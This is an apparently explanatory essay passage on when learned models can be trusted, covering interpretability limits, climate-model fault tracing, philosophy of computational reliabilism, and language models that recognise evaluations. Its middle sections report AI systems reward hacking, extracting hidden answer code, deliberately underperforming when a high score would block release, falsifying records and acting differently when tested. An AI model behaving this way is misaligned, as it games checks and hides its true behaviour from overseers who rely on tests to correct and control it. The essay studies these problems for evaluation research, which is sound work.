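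When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts with randomly chosen replacements. The replacement produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

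In another test, they made the same swap in several kinds of question, for example replacing France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The model gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. These results are much better than chance and show that the patterns influence the answers, but an engineer who relied on such predictions would often be wrong.

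The J-space also accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. Anthropic reports that Claude still conversed normally when the J-space was blocked, but lost its higher-order functions. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division when they gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The pattern for "Spanish" had been active in both tasks, so finding a concept inside a model does not show that the model uses it for the task at hand.

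People can also read the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this reasoning had become a less dependable guide in its model GPT-6 Astra.

### When several explanations fit

Different sets of features can describe the same internal activity, just as the same place can be described as 3 km east and 3 km north of a church or as about 4.2 km north-east of it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on one layer of GraphCast, changing only the random seed. The feature that best matched the positions of cyclones scored 0.51 in one autoencoder and 0.35 in another, and its lead over the next-best feature ranged from 0.31 to 0.03. A researcher who trained only the first autoencoder might have concluded that GraphCast has one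 cyclone feature, while the others would have suggested several.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its type. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) reports that an autoencoder with adjustable curves in place of the usual fixed rule found a richer and less repetitive set of features in a weather model.

Liu and colleagues reply that the broad organisation was the same in all five autoencoders, even though the individual features differed. Information about a cyclone's position was spread over several features, some of which also followed the shape of its low pressure. This is only a partial answer, because the pattern was loose. By their measure, the pressure information in the four leading features was almost all in one feature in some autoencoders and spread over nearly three in others. They also decided to examine four features only after looking at the first autoencoder.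 In deeper layers, the leading position feature matched the storm's position six hours later better than its position at the time. We would expect this if the layers gradually compute the forecast, though the team did not alter any features to test this.

Two networks that behave alike may work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research in which changes to the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums, but argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them all. If so, the mechanisms differ in the way two programs for computing factorials do, and an explanation of one network could still hold after retraining. Even a single network can have conflicting explanations. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks for possible explanations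 and found many incompatible ones that passed the usual tests.

Rival explanations do harm mainly when they imply different results for an untried input that the model will be given, because that is where people wanted an explanation to take the place of theory. A defender can reply that physicists also have rival theories that fit the known facts, and use the disagreements to choose their next experiment. This is a fair defence of interpretability as research, but a user who has to act before anyone does that experiment still doesn't know which explanation to believe.

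### Comparisons with simpler methods

An incomplete explanation might still be useful, but several practical tests in 2025 had disappointing results. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of making language models write about a chosen concept, and found that asking in the prompt worked better than altering autoencoder features. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests, a simple classifier trained on the model's raw internal activity handled unfamiliar kinds of request better than classifiers that used autoencoder features.

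Supporters of autoencoders can answer that the simpler methods work only if someone already knows what to look for. To train a classifier for harmful requests, developers need labelled examples of them. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal something that nobody had thought to test for. Wetzel and colleagues similarly distinguish verifying that a network has learned a suspected concept from discovering one that nobody suspected. The practical tests mostly involved known concepts, so they do not refute this defence. But somebody still has to confirm what a discovered feature does, which can take a lot of further work, as MacMillan and Ouellette's sea-ice feature shows.

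### Tracing a fault to one part

O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, propose a more modest standard for climate science. They want modellers to have component-level understanding of a model, meaning they can trace its good or bad performance to a particular part of it. This requires more than knowing the model's score or which inputs most affect its output. They note that different methods for identifying the important inputs can give incompatible answers about the same prediction. In a 2022 study they cite, 84% of the machine-learning practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

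Climate modellers have often traced faults in this way. In the 1990s, several atmospheric models implied that the ocean carried heat northwards in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, instead of towards the South Pole. Peter Gleckler and colleagues suspected the models' treatment of clouds. When they replaced the simulated effects of clouds on radiation with observed ones, the heat flowed in the right direction. A more recent model, CESM2, warmed too much in response to carbon dioxide. Modellers noticed the problem when its simulation of the last ice age became unstable. The model behaved as expected once they restored an older formula for cloud droplets and ice particles, and they then found that the new formula had incorrect particle concentrations.

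Some learned models allow a similar diagnosis. An early version of FourCastNet became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers suspected the Fourier transform, which represents weather maps as sums of waves. The version they had used treats a map as if its top edge joined its bottom edge, which is wrong for a globe. Boris Bonev and colleagues replaced it with a version designed for spheres, and the forecasts stayed stable for up to a year.

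Tom Beucler and colleagues compared neural networks that replace a simulation's cloud formulas. One had layers that enforce conservation of energy and water, another had only a penalty in its loss for violating conservation, and a third had neither. The third was more accurate than the one with the layers in the present climate, but less accurate than both of the others in a climate 4 °C warmer. Both ways of using the conservation laws therefore helped in the warmer climate, but the modellers could trace the improvement to a specific part of the network only when it had the layers.

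Designers had built the crucial component into both of these models and already knew its purpose. The ordinary weights remained as obscure as before. These successes therefore show the value of building theory into a model more than that of recovering a mechanism afterwards. In O'Loughlin and colleagues' third example, by contrast, nobody had assigned functions to the network's units in advance. David Bau and colleagues examined this network, which generates pictures, in 2018 and found groups of units that produced trees or doors. Turning a group off removed the corresponding objects, and turning off other units removed visual flaws.

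Simulations do not always allow such a neat diagnosis either. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg's point that climate models have "fuzzy" modularity: their behaviour comes from parts that constantly affect one another. In *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science* (2026), O'Loughlin adds that explanations based on components will always be incomplete. He still values them because they help scientists work out what would have happened had one part of the model been different.

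### Which of theory's jobs interpretability can do

Interpretability is currently most useful for finding the source of a fault, though it only sometimes succeeds. Bau's group removed flaws by turning off units, and a developer investigating why GraphCast predicted too weak a hurricane could now start with the features that affect the storm's predicted strength. Climate modellers do something similar when they suspect that a cloud formula is causing an error.

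Predicting how a network will respond to untried inputs is much harder. In large models, researchers can sometimes predict the effect of a change they make themselves, such as replacing "spider" with "ant". But none of these studies of weather models has predicted what an unaltered model will do with an atmosphere unlike any in its training data.

Interpretability findings reveal even less about limits of validity. MacMillan and Ouellette learned by trying it that a 50% increase in the cyclone feature was too much. Zhang and colleagues likewise needed observations to discover that GraphCast's forecasts of record heat were too mild. If someone found a mechanism in the network that holds temperatures down near the old record, forecasters could work out in advance which heatwaves it would affect. But there may be no such mechanism if the mild forecasts come only from averaging over possible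 outcomes.

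## Models that can recognise and exploit a test

Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecasts of record heat were too mild. The forecasts would have been the same if nobody had checked them, because they depend on the starting state of the atmosphere, which contains no information about whether anyone will later compare them with observations. The same is true of simulations. Comparison with observations, controlled experiments and past success all rely on the model behaving the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. People who validated simulations rarely had to state this assumption because they had no reason to doubt it.

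This assumption can be false for language models. A safety test consists largely of text, and its wording or setting may reveal that it is a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe the assumption as central to benchmarks of both ability and safety, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls it "silent". When the assumption fails, the testing itself causes a form of distribution shift, so adding more tests of the same kind does not remove the shift.

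Training can raise a learned model's score without improving the quality the test was meant to measure. This happens in a mild form when modellers tune simulations. A learned model can also behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested, which simulations do not do.

### When the score becomes the target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

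Suppose the clouds in a climate simulation reflect 2 watts per square metre too much sunlight and its sea ice reflects too little by the same amount. A modeller who adjusted the cloud coefficient until the total matched satellite measurements may have caused this cancellation without noticing. The match is then poor evidence that either part is right, and the errors will stop cancelling as the ice melts. But the modeller adjusts only a few coefficients and knows which ones. Changing them could not alter the satellite record or exploit a fault in the program that scores the match.

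Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the system's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose honest work passes an automatic check 60% of the time, while a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the check passes 95% of the time. Once the system happens to find the shortcut, training will favour it. Researchers call exploiting a flaw in this way reward hacking. In its advice on outside evaluations, OpenAI distinguishes reward hacking from "sandbagging", in which a model that shows awareness of an evaluation deliberately underperforms.

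Reward hacking can make a measurement almost meaningless, as METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. It fits a curve to the results, roughly

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

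where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ the time horizon and $b$ a number for how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, then $h$ is 16 hours. If the second figure were 67%, $h$ would be 256 hours. Decisions about how to score a few long tasks can therefore change the result enormously.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted such attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval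 from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, relying on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities. The time horizon was supposed to inform that kind of judgement, but METR had to make this one largely without it.

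In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models became focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to get information about it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

In tests by the company Gray Swan, rates of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A low rate in a test is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

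### What a pass is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and a test catches 90% of unsafe systems and passes every safe one. Ten unsafe systems and 900 safe ones pass, so a system that passes has about a 1.1% chance (10/910) of being unsafe. If a second, independent test catches 90% of the remaining unsafe systems, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 unsafe systems always recognise tests and behave well in them, so they all pass. The test catches 18 of the other 20, so 82 unsafe systems pass along with the 900 safe ones. The chance that a system that passes is unsafe is 82/982, or about 8.4%, only slightly below the 10% chance before the test.

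More generally, let $p$ be the share of systems that are unsafe, $s$ the share of those that always recognise tests, and $c$ the share of the rest that each test catches. After $n$ passes, the probability that a system is unsafe is

$$\frac{p\,[\,s + (1-s)(1-c)^n\,]}{p\,[\,s + (1-s)(1-c)^n\,] + 1 - p}.$$

Repeating the test shrinks $(1-c)^n$ towards zero but leaves $s$ unchanged. In this example the probability cannot fall below 80/980, or about 8.2%, however many tests the system passes.

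The assumption that the systems recognise every test is extreme. If each of the 80 systems had a 70% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, about 3% of them would recognise all of ten tests, and repeating tests would be useful again. But tests from the same team may share giveaways. A system that recognises one would then probably recognise the others, just as networks trained on the same record tend to make the same errors.

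### Evidence that models recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes wrote things like "This looks like a test of alignment" in its reasoning, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also found that this reasoning affected how often the model misbehaved.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya investigated how the remarks arose. They examined versions of the model from one stretch of reinforcement learning, which aimed to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included none. On tests of ability the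 share stayed at zero, so the model had not simply learned to make the remark everywhere.

In one experiment, a model read that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its release. In the control version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common during training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to score badly. If training had simply made the model mention evaluations more often, the increase would probably have appeared in both versions.

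Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor a scenario, whether or not the model identifies it as a test. In many of the alignment tests, metagaming was common while the rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed high, so recognising a test does not guarantee good behaviour in it. Later training had mixed effects. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In the experiment about blocking release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%.

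Anthropic has altered its models' internal activity to find out whether recognising a test changes how they behave. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected a fairly harmless mechanism, in which recognising a test made the model's ethical principles more salient, but could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

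Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage Ivanov quotes from Anthropic's report on the model, inhibiting one signal of test recognition moderately increased misbehaviour, while random changes had much smaller effects. The random changes served as a control, since any interference with a network might make it behave worse.

Test recognition has since become more common. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was in a test. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which voiced this suspicion more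 often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment that gave models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. The added line might also have hinted at what the testers wanted. Either way, measuring cheating only with the line in place would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without it.

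Tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, can also give misleading results if the model recognises them. Developers treat a low score on these tests as reassuring. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that a model might underperform on purpose, whether or not a human told it to, and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

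### A test can also make a model look worse

The probability example assumed that recognising a test makes an unsafe system look safe. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November 2026, in which models looked less safe in a test than in actual use. Hsu and Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

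The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. What they thought the test was measuring mattered most. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should, but 22.8% of the time when they inferred instead that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model that makes this mistake may ignore a genuine warning because it thinks the warning is a trick.

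Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen consider their matching of test cases to real ones approximate, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. But the result makes recognition harder to correct for, because recognising a test can make a model look either safer or less safe. Evaluators therefore can't treat a good score as the best case, and they need to know what the model inferred about each test.

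### Verbal habits and signing apes

Most of this evidence comes from what models write. A model might write "this looks like a test" because similar phrases are common in its training data, without the thought affecting what it does.

Heidari and colleagues examined how well such remarks match a model's internal activity. In six openly available models, they compared the activity for prompts that announced a real user with that for prompts that announced an AI evaluator, and used the difference as a signal to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary conversations. At each model's best layer, the signal was more test-like for a randomly chosen benchmark question than for a randomly chosen conversation more than 70% of the time.

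The models rarely mentioned this recognition. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty test contained no sign of it. The remarks that did appear correlated only weakly with the signal, at below 0.19 in every layer. Yet strengthening the signal made the models mention tests more often. So in these models, counting remarks is a poor way to tell whether the model has recognised a test, and a lack of remarks is weak evidence that it hasn't.

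The internal signal may also be weaker evidence of test recognition than it seems. Benchmark questions differ in style from ordinary conversations, and a signal could separate the two by that difference alone. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that small models responded to the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reasoned from its context. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that some apparent recognition is only familiarity with benchmark questions from the training data.

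Models' ability to recognise a test also needs to be measured separately from their tendency to do so and act on it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell evaluations from real use when asked. In an earlier study of this kind, scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks involving tools and many steps (guessing would score 0.5). Such tests do not measure how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer.

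Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, make the broadest criticism. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and supposedly called a swan a "water bird". Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" mostly repeated requests for an orange.

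Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming have similar faults: they rely on anecdotes, lack controls, rest on weak theory and exaggerate what their results mean. In one study, for instance, researchers told models to do badly on dangerous questions and the models did, which may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that being able to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations doesn't show that a model "knows" it is in a test. An image classifier can distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

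These criticisms are a good reason not to infer hidden intentions from a few striking transcripts. They do less to weaken the claim that recognition undermines validation, because validation fails whenever signs of a test change behaviour, whatever the mechanism. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. The cars had no knowledge or intentions, but their test results were still misleading. Some of the later experiments also include the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, such as the reversed threshold for o3 and the random changes to Claude Opus 4.6.

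The remedy depends on how a model recognises the test. If it responds to the format of multiple-choice questions, developers can change the format, but if it reasons from the whole situation, they need a test that is realistic throughout.

### Realistic tests, monitoring and internal evidence

Developers are trying to make tests more like real use. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after incidents with it, then built new tests from the observed failures. It reports that improving the model on these tests also led to safer behaviour in use. This remedy assumes that any remaining differences between the tests and real use do not affect the model's behaviour. According to Infobae, OpenAI said in December 2026 that more capable models detect artificial details more easily, so the next generation may recognise a test that the current one does not.

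Goodhart's law applies to this remedy too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if developers turn each failure they catch into a test and improve the model until it passes, they may keep selecting for misbehaviour that depends on whether anyone is monitoring. This would remove some failures but leave those that monitoring missed.

Monitoring after release avoids the artificial setting. In the example of 1,000 systems, if monitoring exposed half of the 80 unsafe systems that recognised every test, the chance that a remaining system was unsafe would fall from about 8% to about 4%. But monitors must recognise the harm and stop it in time. If a serious failure happens once in a million conversations, they need to examine about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. They must also assume that the model behaves the same whether or not it is monitored, much as testers must assume that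 it behaves the same in tests and in use. Anthropic cautions in its risk report that models may understand more about how they are monitored than researchers believe.

OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records, among other things. But РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* points out that such a search does not show how often these failures occur in real use. The results also depend on the auditors' access and resources.

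A model's internal activity could reveal that it recognises a test even when it does not say so. If suppressing the relevant signal leaves behaviour unchanged, developers have better reason to trust the test. This assumes that they found the signals that matter and that suppressing them did not disturb anything else. The experiments on Claude partly support this approach, but in Heidari and colleagues' models the signals matched the models' remarks only weakly, which shows how hard it is to confirm what a signal represents.

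METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly and that OpenAI had caught and shared other incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. By contrast, fewer errors in a properly designed test would normally be a reason to trust a weather model more. METR says that to interpret a drop in an AI system's misbehaviour, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional testing before release does not give them.

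## Trusting the institutions that build and check models

Even if METR gets the access it wants to AI developers' internal systems, everyone else will have to take its word for what it finds. Most trust in simulations is second-hand too. A farmer who acts on a frost forecast has never seen the program that produced it, and a meteorologist who has seen it relies on colleagues for the parts she didn't write. The competence and honesty of the people behind a model are therefore a ground for trust in its own right, but philosophers disagree about how far that trust extends to the model.

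### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is Durán and Formanek's view that a reliable process can justify belief in a result even if nobody can follow the computation. They count a simulation as reliable if it tends to produce true results. Of their four sources of reliability, they consider verification and validation strong because these rest on mathematics and measurement, and expert knowledge rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. They offer no way to measure how much the sources differ in strength.

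The sources can also support one another. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that assumed people in each area mix evenly. Infections peaked at about the same time in both, but in the second, 5% to 10% more of the population became infected. The epidemiologists had expected a difference like this, because the assumption of even mixing leaves out the detailed structure of people's contacts. A disagreement that experts can predict and explain reduces trust less than one that surprises them.

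The theory leads to a regress. If a faulty random-number generator sets up Schelling's board, nobody can trust the result, even if the rest of the program is sound. Scientists therefore need evidence that the generator is reliable, and then evidence that the test they used to check it is reliable too. Alvin Goldman's original theory avoids the regress because it doesn't require people to know that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want scientists to give reasons for trusting their methods, so they require a chain of reliable processes, and they admit that they cannot say where it ends. In practice it often ends with people whom nobody checks any further, so experts matter more than their low ranking suggests.

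Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of indicator:

- technical performance, such as accuracy, tolerance of new conditions and careful handling of data;
- scientific practice, meaning how far developers have built established concepts, theories and expertise into the system;
- the social construction of reliability, in which scientists and others debate the outputs, try to replicate them, and accept or reject them.

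Durán's main example of a reliable system is BenevolentAI's software for finding drugs, which draws on medical papers and known relationships between genes, diseases and medicines. In 2020 researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Another researcher, Favalli, warned that the drug blocks signals the body uses to fight viruses and might expose some patients to other infections, such as shingles. The original team accepted limits on who should receive it, and research continued. Durán says this debate helped make the system reliable.

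But the debate and the later clinical trials tested the drug more than the software. Doctors could rely on the trials regardless of what had suggested baricitinib, just as mathematicians could rely on their proof about knots without trusting the network that prompted it. Durán comes close to conceding this when he imagines a version of the software without the built-in medical knowledge and says that the reliability would then shift to the people who interpret its outputs.

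### A face classifier with a high score

Durán's example of an unreliable system is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to label people as criminal or non-criminal from photographs of their faces. They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Durán says the network was right about 95% of the time, but the figure he cites, 0.954, is a score on the same ranking measure that researchers used for Epic's sepsis model, and the share of correct labels can be lower.

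Even if the network correctly labeled 95% of people with convictions and 95% of people without them, its labels would be a poor basis for suspicion. In a town of 10,000 people where 100 have convictions, it would flag 95 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900. About five in six of the people it flagged would have no conviction.

Wu and Zhang checked their method by retraining the network on randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. Durán, who calls work of this kind "just a bunch of data analysis", still thinks nobody should believe the network's outputs, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing connects the network to research on crime.

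His verdict is right, but technical evidence was less clearly insufficient in this example than he suggests. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the photographs of convicted people came from the police, while the others came from the internet, where people tend to post flattering pictures. They suspected that the network had mostly learned to detect smiles. The random labels could not reveal this, because they also broke the connection between a photograph's label and its source. A test on photographs of both groups from a single source might have revealed it without any theory of crime. Knowledge of crime would have helped by making the result so implausible that a careful researcher would have looked for such a flaw.

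Durán also uses the case to argue that looking inside a system cannot justify its outputs, because defending an output by citing the functions that computed it would be circular. But a score on labelled photographs is not an internal function, and a tool that showed the network attending to people's mouths would have given good reason to distrust the network. He allows in a footnote that a defender of such tools could argue along these lines.

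### Whether trust in the makers reaches the model

In *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, Symons and Alvarado (2019) argue that scientists should trust simulations only on the basis of empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. They stress that the norms of science differ from those of ordinary life, where we usually believe a stranger who gives us directions. In *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, Alvarado (2022) proposes that simulations are best understood as instruments. Someone who trusts the theory of optics still needs a reason to trust a particular telescope, because its maker may have ground the lens badly.

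In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three difficulties for the theory. He questions whether warrant passes from the indicators to the system and whether anyone can establish an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features, and he asks how people can cope with opacity about errors.

An engineer's good reputation is evidence that her next bridge will be safe partly because she knows how bridges fail, so she can design against those failures and inspectors know where to look. The developers of a network may be just as competent without knowing what kind of input will make it fail. Their reputation is therefore much weaker evidence of how the network will perform in conditions they have not tested.

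Paul Humphreys objects that reliability depends on how bad a system's errors are as well as how often it makes them. He thinks people should withdraw trust from a system that makes outrageous errors, however rare. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) describes an example in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful printed patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture. Ordinary photographs don't contain the patch, so the classifiers' usual scores didn't reveal the problem.

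Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* replies to Humphreys by setting out conditions for reliability that are meant to rule out such errors. This protects the definition of reliability, but somebody still has to find out whether a given classifier meets them, and nobody knew about the patch until researchers went looking for weaknesses. Durán's 2026 chapter mentions Alvarado's criticisms and those of the philosopher Eamon Duede in a footnote but does not answer them.

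### Neither instrument nor expert

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks, but concludes that this justification is not of a familiar kind.

People trust some instruments because a physical process connects the reading to the world. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle frees an electron in a gas. An electric field accelerates the electron, which frees others, until there is enough charge to detect. Users don't need to understand the process. Galileo kept improving his telescopes even though the optics of his day could not fully explain how they worked.

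Duede puts simulations in another group, instruments that carry out a procedure. People trust these because they know which principles the procedure follows and when those principles apply. A network carries out a procedure too, but nobody can say what general principles its weights follow, or whether they follow any.

Trust in experts depends on reasons that someone has examined. A physicist may accept a theorem she can't check because a respected mathematician proved it and reviewers approved the proof. This gives her good evidence that the proof is sound, but somebody must have examined it. Duede argues that even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them. He suggests that scientists may be developing a new kind of justification by studying networks with the observational and experimental methods they normally use on nature. The experiments on Pangu-Weather and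 FourCastNet fit that description.

Duede may put too much weight on the physical connection. Makers of early thermometers could check a thermometer at a few temperatures and trust it in between, because it responded smoothly to a single quantity. A neural network that forecasts weather takes in millions of numbers, and nobody can test enough combinations to be as confident about the untested ones. If a network had one input and responded smoothly to it, people could calibrate it in much the same way as a thermometer.

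### Who answers for an opaque model

Koskinen starts from the fact that scientists depend on each other. A biologist, for example, may lack the mathematics to check a co-author's statistics. Koskinen considers it widely accepted, and convincing, that scientists in this position need to trust their colleagues in a moral sense, not merely rely on them. A colleague who invents data betrays them, and doesn't just disappoint them as a broken thermometer would. Training, peer review and good records limit how much trust scientists need, but scientists also have to trust the reviewers.

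The same view allows for an instrument that its user doesn't understand, provided that someone else understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that nobody can do this for an essentially opaque AI system. She thinks Durán and Formanek describe scientists' practice well but ignore responsibility. She also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could together count as one responsible agent. Some philosophers allow this for people and their tools, but usually only if the person could notice when something went wrong. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might well miss a subtler mistake.

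Her argument seems to require more understanding than people need to take responsibility. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, and drug companies take responsibility for some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully knows. The companies can still run honest trials, report side effects and withdraw a drug that does harm. An AI developer could take responsibility for a network in the same way.

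Koskinen has a stronger case on value judgements. When a hospital sets the threshold for a sepsis alert, somebody decides how many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch one more case. But if training produces a network that misses more cases among older patients than younger ones, nobody chose that difference, and the hospital may not know about it.

### When approval is evidence

One objection to Durán's social indicators is that people sometimes accept bad systems, as hundreds of hospitals did when they adopted Epic's sepsis model. An institution's approval is good evidence for a model only if the institution would probably not have approved a bad one.

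Suppose half of all models are sound. A sound model passes a certain test 90% of the time, and an unsound one 30% of the time. If developers publish every result, a model that passes has a probability of being sound of

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.3} = 75\%.$$

Now suppose that developers can run up to five independent versions of the test and publish only a pass. Nearly every sound model will pass at least once, but so will $1-0.7^5 \approx 83\%$ of the unsound ones. The probability that a model with a published pass is sound falls to $1/1.83$, or about 55%, even though every published result is true. Readers therefore need to know whether the checker is independent of the developer, what the checker could examine, and whether failures are made public.

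ECMWF scores its own forecasts, so it is not an independent judge, but it follows internationally agreed rules and compares the forecasts with weather that others can also observe. It would therefore have difficulty hiding a bad forecast. It also published unwelcome results about its learned model, including that the cyclones it predicted were too weak. Zhang's and Biegert's teams publicly reported different conclusions about GraphCast and later worked together to find out why they differed.

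Biochemists test predictions against answers that the contestants cannot have seen. Every two years since 1994, a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has used proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or soon will, but have not published. Contestants receive the sequence of amino acids and must submit a predicted shape by a deadline. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured shape without knowing who made them. A standard score averages four percentages:

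$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within $d$ ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions, after a computer has lined up the two shapes. If the percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84.

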